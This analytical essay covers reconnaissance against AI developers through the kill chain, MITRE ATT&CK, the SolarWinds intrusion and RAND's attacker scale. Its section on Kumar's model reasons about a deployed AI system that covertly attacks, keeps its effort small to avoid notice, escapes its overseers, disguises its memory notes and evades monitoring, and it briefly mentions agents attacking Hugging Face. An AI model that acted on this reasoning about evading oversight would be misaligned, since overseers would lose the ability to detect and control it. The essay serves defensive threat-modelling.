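# Reconnaissance against AI developers before an attack

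## What reconnaissance is and why AI developers attract it

Reconnaissance is gathering information about a target to plan a later action against it. Computer security borrowed the term from the military for the research an intruder does before breaking in, such as finding out who works at a company, which suppliers it depends on, what software it runs and how it guards its buildings. AI developers (companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are now among the targets, as are firms and people close to them. The person gathering the information may work for a state service or a rival company, or may already work for the developer. An AI system could also do it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a paper on what developers of the most advanced models might borrow from computer security, counted "sophisticated goal-directed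 AI systems" among the threat actors, alongside states and non-state groups.

### Where reconnaissance stops

Reconnaissance is gathering information that an adversary can use to plan future operations. This definition comes from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The information may help the attacker get in or decide what to go after once inside, but often it just leads to more reconnaissance.

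Discovery is the same activity from inside a system the attacker can already reach. MITRE describes it as working out what the intruder can control and what lies around the entry point. Learning from a company's website that it has an office in Zurich is reconnaissance, while looking up which accounts have administrator rights after logging in with a stolen password is discovery. The difference matters because discovery takes place on machines that the defender owns and can monitor, and most reconnaissance doesn't.

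This division doesn't fit insiders well. An insider is a person, or by extension an AI system, with authorised access to an organisation. Because insiders already have access, nearly everything they look up counts as discovery, including what they looked up years before they thought of doing any harm.

The attack itself begins when the attacker acts against the target, for example by sending a malicious attachment, copying files or threatening an employee. This boundary is a little arbitrary. ATT&CK classifies deceptive messages that fish for information as reconnaissance, separate from ordinary phishing, which aims to run malicious code on the victim's machine. But an employee who has just given away a password over the phone may feel that the attack has already started.

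Ordinary intelligence gathering doesn't lead to an attack. Journalists, investors, competitors' strategists and foreign ministry analysts may read the same job advertisements and follow the same researchers on social media as an attacker, but most of them have no plan to act against the company. An observer usually can't see whether someone has such a plan.

### The kill chain

The best-known account of where reconnaissance fits in an attack comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) objected to the security profession's habit of responding only after a break-in had succeeded. They were writing about advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are well-resourced groups, usually linked to a state, that pursue chosen targets over months or years. These groups come back after each failure, so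 a defender who studies only the moment of entry learns too little to prepare for the next attempt.

Lockheed Martin's analysts borrowed a model from US military targeting doctrine, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military calls this sequence a kill chain because a failure at any step stops the whole process. The analysts' version for computer intrusions has seven stages. The right-hand column below shows what they recovered about each stage of an attempted intrusion at their company in March 2009.

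| Stage | What the attacker does | The attempt of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses a target and studies it, for instance through conference proceedings and mailing lists | A choice of five recipients, and a form identical to one on a professional body's website |
| Weaponization | Hides malicious software in an ordinary-looking file | A PDF with the form on top and a backdoor underneath |
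| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, typically by email, website or USB stick | An email about the professional body's technical committees |
| Exploitation | Triggers the hidden code, through a software flaw or by fooling the user | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had announced but not yet repaired |
| Installation | Leaves a lasting way back in | The backdoor's installer |
| Command and control | Connects the backdoor to an outside server and takes over by hand | The server's address |
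| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | None, since the defenders had stopped the attempt |

The analysts knew about the first row only by inference. The email claimed to come from someone at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and the harmless form inside it matched, byte for byte, a document on the institute's public website. From this and the list of recipients, the analysts inferred that the attackers had done research beforehand. Hutchins and colleagues don't report observing that research, and it's hard to see how they could have, because the website belonged to someone else.

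A second email followed the next day, with a document about a missile defence conference from the same site. The third, on 23 March, offered pictures of celebrities without make-up and used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. Although the bait and the exploit were new, the attackers had reused the same backdoor and one of the same internet addresses. The analysts had both on file, so this attempt failed too.

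### ATT&CK, and the trouble with stages

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 to help defenders spot intruders already inside Windows networks. It classifies attackers' behaviour by tactic, the reason for an action, and technique, the way they carry it out. MITRE now lists fifteen tactics. Reconnaissance is first and Discovery is tenth, and each has its own techniques. The kill chain has no separate stage for discovery, so exploring the network after breaking in has to fit somewhere in its last two stages.

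A common criticism of the kill chain is that real attackers skip stages, go back and repeat them, or run several at once. Microsoft tells its customers the same, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that ATT&CK's tactics have no order and may not all occur in one intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. In *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis at Leiden, Pols combined the kill chain and ATT&CK into a "unified" kill chain with eighteen stages. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) notes that attackers can skip or repeat stages in this model. The same paper describes a rival model, drawn from published reports of real attacks, that has no reconnaissance stage because it covers only what attackers do to the victim.

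The overlap between discovery and reconnaissance matters most when a target has suppliers. Attackers who go through a software supplier to reach its customers, as in the SolarWinds intrusion, can do discovery on the supplier and reconnaissance on the customers at the same time.

The complaint is correct as a description of attackers, but it weakens the case for the kill chain less than it seems to, because the stages were always mainly for the defender's use. A company can't watch everything, and it can use a list of the things an attacker generally has to get done to decide where watching might help. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, defend the kill chain on these grounds. They then use it to ask which stages take an attacker the most time, money and skill, and whether AI could greatly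 reduce what those stages require.

They based their answer on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their examples of reconnaissance include researching a target's infrastructure and interpreting a public database of a target's personnel, which is tedious clerical work that language models do well. They also found that tests of AI models' hacking abilities concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected reconnaissance. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in a literature survey, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. They rated AI-aided reconnaissance as demonstrated in real attacks, though not yet on a large scale, and cited Salmon Typhoon, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, which had used language models to gather information about victims. Both papers describe early 2025 and the models of that time, so their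 estimates of scale are probably too low by now. The economic point is less dated. Studying a target carefully used to take so much effort that attackers did it only for a few valuable victims, and reducing that effort makes more victims worth studying.

### What there is to learn about an AI developer

An attacker may want to know about a developer's staff, its infrastructure and its safety measures.

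Information about staff starts with who works on what and who can open which door or read which file. It can extend to where people live and what pressures they are under, such as debts, a sick parent, relatives in another country or a grudge against a manager. A harmless example is the author list of a research paper, which names the people who built a system and sometimes states who did which part. ATT&CK covers names, email addresses, roles and access because its subject is computer networks, and an employee matters there mostly as a way in. A state intelligence service may also want to recruit the employee.

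Infrastructure means suppliers, networks and buildings. From a routine press release naming the cloud company that will host a developer's models, an attacker learns of another company to study. ATT&CK has an entry for business relationships because contractors and service providers often have connections into their clients' networks. It also has entries for premises and working hours.

People easily confuse two kinds of safety measures. Security controls protect the company, and include badge readers, firewalls, monitoring software and the team that reads the alerts. Safeguards restrict what a model will do, for instance by making it refuse certain requests. ATT&CK's reconnaissance entries cover security controls, including card and biometric readers, but not safeguards, which most organisations don't have. A harmless example of information about safeguards is the safety report that a developer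 publishes with a new model, which describes what the model refuses and how the company tested it. An outsider who wants to misuse the model would want to know about its safeguards. So would an AI adversary, an AI system that acts against an organisation's interests, because a model inside its own developer is restrained mainly by safeguards and monitoring.

### What an attacker could gain

Hutchins and colleagues wrote that advanced persistent threats (APTs) target sensitive economic, proprietary or national security information. A leading AI developer holds all three kinds in one place, and some of that information is unusually easy to move.

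The most portable target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the computers or the years of research. To plan such a theft, an attacker would mainly need to know about infrastructure and security controls. Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, are harder to steal all at once because they are spread over code, documents and people's heads. For these, knowing the staff is more useful than knowing the network, because the quickest way to get a method may be to hire, befriend or deceive somebody who understands it.

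Sabotage would damage the developer's work without taking it, by corrupting data or disabling systems. An attacker can coerce staff as a means to any of these goals, since a threatened employee can do things from inside that an outsider can't. Coercion can also be the goal itself, if the attacker wants a researcher to stop talking or leave.

Advance knowledge of policy differs from the other targets because it can be an attacker's final goal. Rivals, investors and foreign governments all value knowing what a developer means to release, what it will tell a regulator and what officials have told it in confidence. An attacker who wants only that information may never do anything that looks like an attack.

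Firms connected to an AI developer also attract reconnaissance because they can offer a way into it. The kill chain paper notes that intruders sometimes compromise a machine only to reach others. A small contractor may be worth attacking only for its login to a large AI company.

### Why it is hard to see

Defenders have the fewest tools at the reconnaissance stage. The 2011 paper includes a grid of defensive measures, with a row for each stage of an attack and a column for each action a defender might take: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy. The reconnaissance row has entries in two of the six columns, for firewall rules and analysis of visits to the company's website. Both work only if the attacker touches something the company owns.

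Attackers can often gather information about a target without accessing its systems. ATT&CK's reconnaissance entries cover sources such as social media, search engines, public code repositories and commercial databases. MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) gives the example of FIN7, a criminal group that chose its victims by filtering companies by revenue in Zoominfo, a business information service. Such activity is hard to detect because sales departments run similar searches every day, alarms would mostly be false, and much of it happens where the target can't see. MITRE therefore advises organizations to limit the sensitive information they make public and to concentrate on detecting later stages of an attack. Limiting public information is awkward for AI developers, who publish research, recruit openly and face pressure to disclose more about safety.

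Even a defender who saw everything would have to guess at motives. In 2009, a visit to the aeronautics institute's website to download a committee form looked like any other visit, and nobody could tell it was reconnaissance until the form came back with a backdoor in it. The public record therefore mostly contains reconnaissance that preceded an attack somebody noticed. Preparation that came to nothing leaves little trace, and so does preparation for an attack nobody has found, so we can't use known cases to estimate how often reconnaissance leads to an attack.

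We can still learn something from the eight cases that follow if we ask the same five questions of each. Some of the cases are events and others are threat models, which are stated assumptions about who might attack, what they want and how they would go about it.

1. What did the attacker collect? Staff, infrastructure and safety measures each point to different aims.
2. Over how long? Accounts of break-ins usually give the dwell time, from entry to detection, which leaves out all the preparation before entry.
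3. Who did it? RAND, an American research institute, ranks attackers on a five-step scale from amateurs to the most capable states, and patience tends to rise with rank.
4. Did an attack follow? If none did, the collecting may have been ordinary intelligence work, or the attacker may have given up, or may still be waiting.
5. How do we know? A court record, a company's statement about its own misfortune and an inference from a leftover PDF deserve different degrees of trust, and a threat model, however careful, may describe something that nobody has yet done.

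## The SolarWinds intrusion and a model of AI attackers built on it

SolarWinds is a software company in Texas, not an AI developer, and the spies who broke into it in 2019 went on to break into government departments and technology firms. The case matters for AI developers because investigators reconstructed the attackers' preparation in unusual detail, and because a researcher used it in 2023 to estimate how long an AI system would need for an attack of the same size.

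Orion, one of SolarWinds' most popular products, lets technicians monitor their whole network on one screen, from the firewalls to the office printers. Whoever controls Orion can see most of what its owner can see. The attackers hid a backdoor in an Orion update, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to its customers. This was a supply chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a target through one of its suppliers. The White House blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, but Russia denied responsibility.

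### Learning how SolarWinds makes software

Estimates of how long the attackers prepared depend on when they arrived, and SolarWinds has given two dates. Its January 2021 timeline, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (SUNBURST is the backdoor), put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. In May 2021 the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, told a security conference that the attackers had been doing "very early recon activities" in January 2019, according to Tucker (2021), in *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known*.

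A written update from SolarWinds at about the same time gives more detail. The attackers used stolen login details for at least nine months of "research and surveillance" before they tried anything. They had access to the company's email, internal systems and software development environment. They copied files that SolarWinds believes contained source code, and they read some employees' email. They may also have taken files containing customers' names, email addresses and the IP addresses they use to download software, all of which are held in the customer portal, but SolarWinds can't tell what was in those files. If the files did hold customer data, the attackers could already study the customers too.

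The January date comes from SolarWinds itself. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, repeats the date but attributes it to Ramakrishna. The security firm Symantec (2021) quoted him as saying only that the attackers "may have been" inside by then. SolarWinds doesn't know exactly when or how they got in. January is the earliest trace of them, but they may have got in earlier.

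There are still good reasons to believe the earlier date. It makes SolarWinds look worse, because it means the company missed the intruders for 23 months instead of 15. DomainTools, which studies internet infrastructure, also concluded with medium confidence that the campaign was active before October 2019, and pointed out that the same group had stayed hidden in other victims' networks for several years.

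We know almost nothing about what the attackers did before they got in. One possible reason they chose SolarWinds is that its marketing website listed the businesses and government agencies that used its software. Two security analysts told NPR's April 2021 investigation, *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, that the page was like a shopping list for adversaries. Ramakrishna replied that many companies publish such lists and that he didn't think it was why the attackers had chosen SolarWinds, but the company took the page down anyway. Nobody has shown that the attackers read it, and if they did, their visit would have looked like a potential customer's.

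According to SolarWinds' timeline, as reported by the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers were in the company's systems on 4 September 2019 and ran their first known test on 12 September. They inserted a small piece of code that only checked what kind of processor a computer had. Adam Meyers, who led the analysis of the tampered update at the security company CrowdStrike, told NPR that this was a proof of concept. The attackers wanted to find out whether they could change the software without breaking its digital seal, and whether the change would appear in the version that customers download. The change appeared in the October release.

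To get that far, the attackers had to know when the developers were about to assemble a new version, and that software companies usually review their code before that step. They made their change after the review and left the stored source code alone. Ramakrishna said the January reconnaissance "explains what they were able to do in September or October of 2019", according to Duo, a security company.

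No further activity by the attackers is known for the next five months. They may have been waiting or writing the backdoor, which they brought with them when they came back in February 2020. By then they had also learned how Orion communicates with its servers, well enough to make their own messages look like Orion's. They put the finished backdoor into the software on 20 February, more than a year after the first trace of them in the company's systems.

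### Choosing a hundred victims from 18,000

SolarWinds released the tampered versions between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The attackers had more victims than they could use, so they had to find out which ones were worth pursuing. They could not reach customers who never installed the update or who ran it on a server without internet access. On other machines, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks. The attackers had set up a system that sent them a short profile of each potential target, and they used these profiles to decide which targets to pursue further.

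For most customers, the attackers had a way in but didn't use it. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of its customers. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies, according to ChannelE2E, another trade publication. The difference between the two counts is small next to 18,000. CyOTE, a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, studied an energy company that downloaded the update and likewise found that few victims saw any activity after the first infection (CyOTE, 2025).

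The few organisations that the hackers chose included the Treasury, the Pentagon, Intel, Cisco and Microsoft. Microsoft said that the hackers had studied small portions of its source code, including parts of the security and identity software in its cloud service, Azure. They also stole the tools that FireEye, a security company, used to test its clients' defences. Both thefts gave the attackers information that they could use against other organisations, and in campaigns like this, information stolen from one victim often serves as reconnaissance on the next.

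The attackers also seem to have known what the defenders monitored. The National Security Agency watches foreign networks for signs of a coming attack, so the attackers worked from servers inside the United States, rented from Amazon and GoDaddy. Christopher Krebs, who had run the agency that protects government networks, told NPR that the SVR understood the NSA's habits quite well. The government's own detection system, Einstein, recognised only known threats and didn't scan software updates.

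In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. A month later Steven Adair, founder of the security company Volexity, traced odd activity on a client's computers to what may have been a bad SolarWinds update. He fixed the client's problem but told nobody, because he thought he had too little evidence. In the autumn another security company, Palo Alto Networks, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It and SolarWinds investigated together, couldn't find the source, and closed the case.

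FireEye found the intrusion because someone on its security team noticed that an employee had two phones registered on the network, and called her. The second phone wasn't hers. Over several weeks, FireEye's staff traced the intrusion to the Orion update, and on 12 December 2020 the company phoned SolarWinds. The public learned of it the next day.

CyOTE counted 243 traces that a defender might have observed over the 19 steps of the attack. But these were inside the energy company's network or at its edge, and the company had no way to see what the attackers had done at SolarWinds in 2019.

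### What dwell time leaves out

Security companies usually measure an attacker's patience by dwell time. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for its clients, publishes the current figures in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers its work in 2025.

| Intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median 14 days (11 days in 2024) |
| Espionage | Median 122 days |
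| North Korean IT workers | Median 122 days |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | Average 393 days |

The overall median covers two very different kinds of attacker. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes criminals who want immediate results and spies who want to keep their access. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another taking over, and the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the overall median rose mainly because it saw more spies and more North Korean workers.

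Dwell time starts at entry, so none of these figures includes the time the attackers spent preparing. For example, a SolarWinds customer that installed the update in March 2020 had a dwell time of about nine months. Before that, the attackers had spent 14 months inside SolarWinds, learning what they needed to reach that customer. Those 14 months count as dwell time for SolarWinds, but for the customer they were preparation, so the customer's figure leaves them out.

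The date an intrusion began is often a guess too. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, and Mandiant warns that they then can't work out how an intruder who has been there for more than a year got in. SolarWinds had to revise its own start date by eight months.

In 14% of all cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the dwell time ended when the attackers told the victim about the break-in because they wanted to be paid. A short dwell time in such a case means that the attackers were ready to make their demand, and they may have spent a week or a year preparing. Mandiant's figures also include only intrusions that somebody found.

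Kutscher gives one figure related to preparation, Mandiant's estimate that attackers now exploit a software flaw on average seven days before its maker releases a patch. Someone must have found those flaws in advance. But the figure doesn't measure how much anyone studied particular companies, which is different from finding flaws in widely used products.

### Kumar's estimate of the work

Stories about dangerous AI often include a step in which the system hacks into a laboratory or a government department, but they rarely explain how. Iyngkarran Kumar tried to explain this step in *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats* (2023), which he wrote during a research fellowship on AI risk. He treated the campaigns of advanced persistent threats (APTs) as a reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate an unfamiliar one.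 If we know how much work such a campaign takes people, we can ask how long an AI system would need to do the same work.

He calls the amount of work the attack workload and measures it in hours of skilled human labour. The main evidence is a remark to the US Senate by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reports how Smith got his number. Microsoft had looked at the engineering steps it had seen in the attack and asked itself how many engineers had probably worked on them, and the answer was "at least a thousand". Kumar didn't trust this, because executives whose companies have been hacked have a reason to exaggerate the hackers' strength. He assumed 200 people instead. He also assumed that they hadn't all worked for the whole campaign, and gave each of them the equivalent of eight full weeks:

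200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

As a check, Kumar considered the servers that such groups use to hide their location. APT1, a Chinese group, had about a thousand. His intuition was that building a network that size would by itself take at least 10,000 hours. For the rest of the paper, he used 10,000 hours as a lower bound for the whole attack, which is less than a sixth of his own estimate for SolarWinds.

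To turn hours of work into calendar time, Kumar describes an AI system with three numbers:

T = W / (N × V × F)

W is the attack workload and T is the time the attack takes. N is the number of agents, each a copy of the AI model working on its own, and V is how fast each agent works compared with a human. A hundred agents at five times human speed do 500 hours of human work every hour.

F is the share of the agents' actions that go into the attack. Kumar is thinking of a system that secretly pursues its own aims while doing other work for people. Somebody would notice if it stopped that work to write malicious software. He thinks even F = 0.1 is too high, because the system would get about 10% less of its real work done. With F = 0.01, the hundred agents do five hours of human work on the attack every hour, so 10,000 hours of work takes them 2,000 hours, or 83 days without a break. Kumar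 counts anything from 1 to 100 days as feasible.

His paper has a table of three examples. The version below adds a column for his other workload, 64,000 hours, and corrects a mistake.

| Example | N | V | F | T if W = 10,000 hours | T if W = 64,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 hours, or 417 days (Kumar printed 100 hours) | 64,000 hours, or about 7 years |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours, or 83 days | 12,800 hours, or 533 days |
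| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes | 0.64 hours, or 38 minutes |

The mistake is in the first example. Ten agents at ten times human speed do 100 hours of work an hour, but only 1% of that goes into the attack, so they need 10,000 hours. Leaving out F gives Kumar's figure of 100 hours. He meant the example to show an attack that takes four days, but the system he describes would need more than a year, which isn't feasible by his own standard.

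The second example is correct, but it depends heavily on the workload. The same hundred agents would need 83 days under one of Kumar's estimates, which is within his feasible range, but 533 days under the other, which is far outside it. Only the third example holds under both estimates. Kumar sets such systems aside as "strong superintelligence" because he couldn't think of a way to monitor or stop an attack that takes minutes.

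He also applied the formula to the stages of a model's life. During training he expected close supervision and few copies, so he set N = 10, V = 5 and F = 0.001, which gives 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. During testing by outsiders he assumed up to 100 copies and expected the attack to take hundreds of days, so a model that understood its situation would do better to wait.

Kumar thought the danger came later, once customers had started to rely on the system. In his example, Tesla gradually lets an OpenAI model into its factories, first as 20 copies that email suppliers and watch the security systems, and eventually as 200 copies that 30 people supervise. He didn't put numbers into the formula for this stage. If we keep V = 5 and F = 0.01, the 200 copies would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

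The most extreme case is a model that copies itself to a computer outside its overseers' control, which Kumar calls exfiltration. Nobody is watching the copy, so F could rise to 1. The ten agents that needed 23 years during training would then need 200 hours, or just over eight days. F makes more difference than anything else in Kumar's examples, but it also has the least evidence behind it. He acknowledges this and says the figures only illustrate the framework.

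### How far to trust the numbers

The headcount is the weakest part of the workload estimate. Kumar's estimate is 64,000 hours, but with Smith's thousand engineers and Kumar's eight weeks, it would be 320,000. Kumar also dated the campaign from October 2019, which makes it 14 months long. If we start in January 2019 and assume that people worked the same share of their time, his 64,000 hours become about 105,000.

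The estimate may also be too high. The malicious code Meyers's team isolated was only 3,500 lines long. That doesn't suggest a thousand programmers, though many people could still have been involved, since most of the work may have gone into finding out where to put the code. A reader of Kumar's post objected that skilled workers vary enormously and that 10,000 hours was probably too high. The reply below the post accepted much of this, saying that an exceptional team might need hundreds or thousands of hours, although hundreds seemed implausible, and that a poor team might need hundreds of thousands. At 1,000 hours, the hundred agents in the second example would finish in just over eight days.

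It's also unclear outside the SVR how the 64,000 hours were divided between building the backdoor and exploring victims' networks. The SVR used the campaign against about a hundred organisations, an average of 640 hours each. Kumar applies all 64,000 hours to an AI system trying to break into one laboratory. That figure would be right if nearly all the work went into the backdoor, which the attackers had to build regardless of the number of victims, but much too high if most of it went into exploring a hundred networks.

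Kumar assumes that each agent has roughly the skills of an ordinary person, including the ability to make and follow long plans. He argues that an attacker who has to keep outwitting human defenders needs something close to human intelligence. An ordinary person would take longer than a trained hacker, but he ignores this and calls the result a worst case.

I don't think that's quite right.

A real AI system could be faster than experts at some of the work and very bad at the rest. Language models already do the clerical side of reconnaissance well. But if a system does nine tenths of a job in minutes and gets stuck on the last tenth, that last tenth determines how long the attack takes. An average speed such as V doesn't show this.

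The formula also treats the work as perfectly divisible, so that 500 people can finish in a day what one person does in 500 days. This is nearly true of some reconnaissance, such as sorting through the profiles of thousands of customers, but other steps have to be done in order. The attackers couldn't know whether their method worked until the October release came out with their test inside it, and a larger team wouldn't have learned this any sooner.

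SolarWinds published that release on its own schedule. The attackers then had to wait for customers to install the update, and the backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks. Kumar's formula doesn't include this kind of delay. We could add it by writing T = W / (N × V × F) + D, where D is the time the attacker spends waiting for other people. In the third example, the agents would do their six minutes of work and then wait months for the next version of Orion.

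An attacker that fast might choose a route that involves less waiting. The SVR wanted to stay hidden in many networks and could wait. OpenAI's agents needed only days for their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Are state hackers a good guide to AI attackers?

Kumar's best argument for the comparison is that organisations with very valuable secrets have usually dealt with the well-known ways of breaking in. An attacker therefore has to find a new way, which requires studying the target, gathering resources and testing tools. An AI system would face the same defences as the SVR did. The comparison also makes people spell out the steps behind a phrase like "the AI hacks into the laboratory". SolarWinds was a long series of steps, and defenders had a chance to notice something at several of them.

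But an AI system that a company has put to work is more like an insider than a foreign spy. The SVR had to break into SolarWinds from outside, while Kumar's factory model already has legitimate access to the network it runs on, the email system and perhaps the code. It can also make more copies of itself if its overseers let it, while an intelligence service has to recruit and train people. We also don't know what its goals would be. A spy has reason to be patient because he gets more out of a network the longer he stays, but an AI system that expected its developer to replace it soon would have a reason to hurry.

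The workload in Kumar's model also depends on the campaign he chose, which was one of the largest ever discovered and very different from most intrusions. If he had started from the criminals in Mandiant's figures, who hand over access to a victim's network in seconds, the workload would have been much smaller. His choice is defensible because he was interested in attacks on the best-protected targets, but an AI system could do a lot of damage to targets with weaker defences. He also left out defenders who use AI, though he expected the most sophisticated ones to do so.

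State campaigns are therefore a better guide to what an AI attacker would have to learn than to how long it would take. Any attacker who wants to get into a company through its software supplier has to understand how the supplier builds and releases its software. But the 83-day figure is Kumar's rough lower bound on the work divided by a guess about how much an AI system could do without being caught.

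### Watching an AI system prepare

Kumar's proposals for early warning don't depend much on the exact numbers. He focuses on the period before any malicious code reaches the target, because he thinks most of the work in a large attack happens then. Defenders normally see very little of this period, but the company that runs an AI system can watch the attacker's own computers.

Kumar first suggests monitoring the system's long-term memory. A language model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long project has to save notes and read them again later. Kumar imagines a system that does five hours' worth of reconnaissance in an hour and then spends an hour dealing with its human overseers. It would have to save its notes before each break and retrieve them afterwards, about 200 times for 1,000 hours' worth of reconnaissance. The overseers could search the notes for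 anything unrelated to the system's job, such as a list of computers it had broken into. They could also limit the size of the memory or wipe it from time to time.

He presents these as open questions. Searching an agent's notes is easy if they are in plain English, but many agents store them as lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Keeping the memory small or wiping it often makes the agent worse at its real work. The agent might also write its notes so that they look harmless. An agent with a legitimate job at a software company might have good reason to keep notes on release dates and customers, and the SolarWinds attackers could have learned a good deal from such notes.

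The second suggestion is to watch for a system acquiring servers. An AI system that starts out on one company's network has none of the relay computers that large groups use to disguise their traffic. Kumar thought it would probably get them by sending phishing emails on a large scale and infecting the computers of people who fell for them. Simpler AI tools that recognise such emails might then catch it. He pointed out that an infected computer can stay silent for weeks or months until the attack begins. The overseers might then see a jump in network traffic, but only after the preparation is over.

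Both suggestions assume that the model hasn't already escaped. Kumar admits that this is a big assumption, because a system capable of such an attack would gain so much from escaping that it would probably try that first. He hopes that the models' size would make an escape easy to spot. He writes that a model with 100 trillion parameters, at four bytes each, would take up hundreds of gigabytes. The correct figure is 400 terabytes, about a thousand times more, which strengthens his argument. Compression would weaken it, and he expects companies to have strong commercial reasons to compress their models.

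If the model does plan to escape first, he thinks watching its memory is still useful, as long as the escape takes hundreds or thousands of hours of reconnaissance. If it takes only tens of hours, there may be too little to find. Watching for servers becomes less useful in either case, because a model that has escaped probably needs fewer of them.

The SolarWinds intrusion raises another difficulty for the second suggestion. The SVR rented its American servers from ordinary hosting companies, so it didn't need a wave of deceptive emails to get them. An AI system with access to a payment account could do the same, and its overseers would be more likely to find out from the bills than from an email filter.

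## RAND's scale of attackers and what it assumes about preparation

Kumar measured an attack by the hours of work it would take, and RAND measures attackers in much the same way. Its scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which covers what a developer would have to do to stop different attackers from copying its best model. Later work on protecting AI developers has borrowed the scale.

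### Five sizes of attacker

RAND defines five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money that go into a single operation. The rough conversion into hours of work in the table's last column is not RAND's. It assumes that "several" means five for days and six for weeks or months, that "years" means three, and that everyone works 40 hours a week with two weeks' holiday a year.

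| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 40 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker working alone | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 240 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang, industrial spies or an insider | 10 experienced professionals (or an insider with fewer resources but more access) | Several months | Up to $1 million | 10,000 |
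| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on an ordinary job | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | 200,000 |
| OC5 | Top state on one of its highest priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion | 6 million |

On this conversion, Kumar's lower bound of 10,000 hours is an OC3 operation, which a criminal gang could manage. His 64,000 hours for SolarWinds fall between OC3 and OC4. But he also assumed 200 people, and the attackers were active for nearly two years. Both figures are above OC4, so the campaign doesn't fit a single level of the scale.

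For reconnaissance, the calendar time an attacker has matters more than the hours of work. An OC1 attacker with a few days can read whatever is already public about a developer, but has no time to wait for new events. With several months, an OC3 gang would probably see a model launch and a few people changing jobs. An OC4 operation has a year, which covers each annual event once, such as the big research conferences. The SVR spent 14 months inside SolarWinds before the first tampered update went out, which is longer than an OC4 operation has in total.

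RAND's ten OC3 professionals are specialists in information security. OC4 is the first level to include people trained in human intelligence, which means recruiting and deceiving people, and people who know how to get into buildings.

The time limits apply only to the operation itself, and an OC5 attacker starts with infrastructure and access that it has built up over decades. In one of RAND's examples, hackers based in China broke into the US government's personnel office and reached tens of millions of records from security clearance forms, on which applicants list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. A state with such files has already done part of its reconnaissance on any AI company employee who once held a clearance.

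Insiders don't fit the time limits either, since they may know all they need before they decide to steal anything. RAND put insiders and gangs on the same level because defending against them costs about the same, though the defences partly differ.

AI could also make the levels less distinct. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. One person with a few dozen agents might complete an OC3 gang's hours of work in several weeks, but could observe changes at the developer only during those weeks.

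### Which attacks need preparation

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included only steps that directly help break through a defence, so reconnaissance isn't on the list. But 18 of the vectors fall into four categories (human intelligence, physical access, suppliers, and eavesdropping or other unusual access to data), and most of those 18 would be hard to use against a company the attacker knew nothing about.

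RAND notes that bribery and extortion often start with a search for someone who has access and is vulnerable or influential. The recruiter can hide who they work for and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that they have a plan to slow it down. To do this, the recruiter has to know what the employee thinks, and many AI researchers post their views online.

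Placing a spy among job applicants takes years of preparation but not much reconnaissance. Many organisations hire by similar criteria, so a state can train its candidates long before it picks a company.

An attacker who wants physical access has to know the premises. In one of RAND's cases, thieves posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke-recording devices on computers at a Japanese bank's London office. They presumably knew that cleaners came at night and that nobody would question them. If the office is too well guarded, an attacker can go after an employee's laptop at home or in a hotel room, but then has to know where the employee lives or travels.

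To attack a company through its suppliers, an attacker needs to know who the suppliers are and have some idea of what each can access. The hackers who stole payment details from the American retailer Target got in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Stuxnet was software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the people behind it attacked five vendors and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant.

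### How RAND arrived at its estimates

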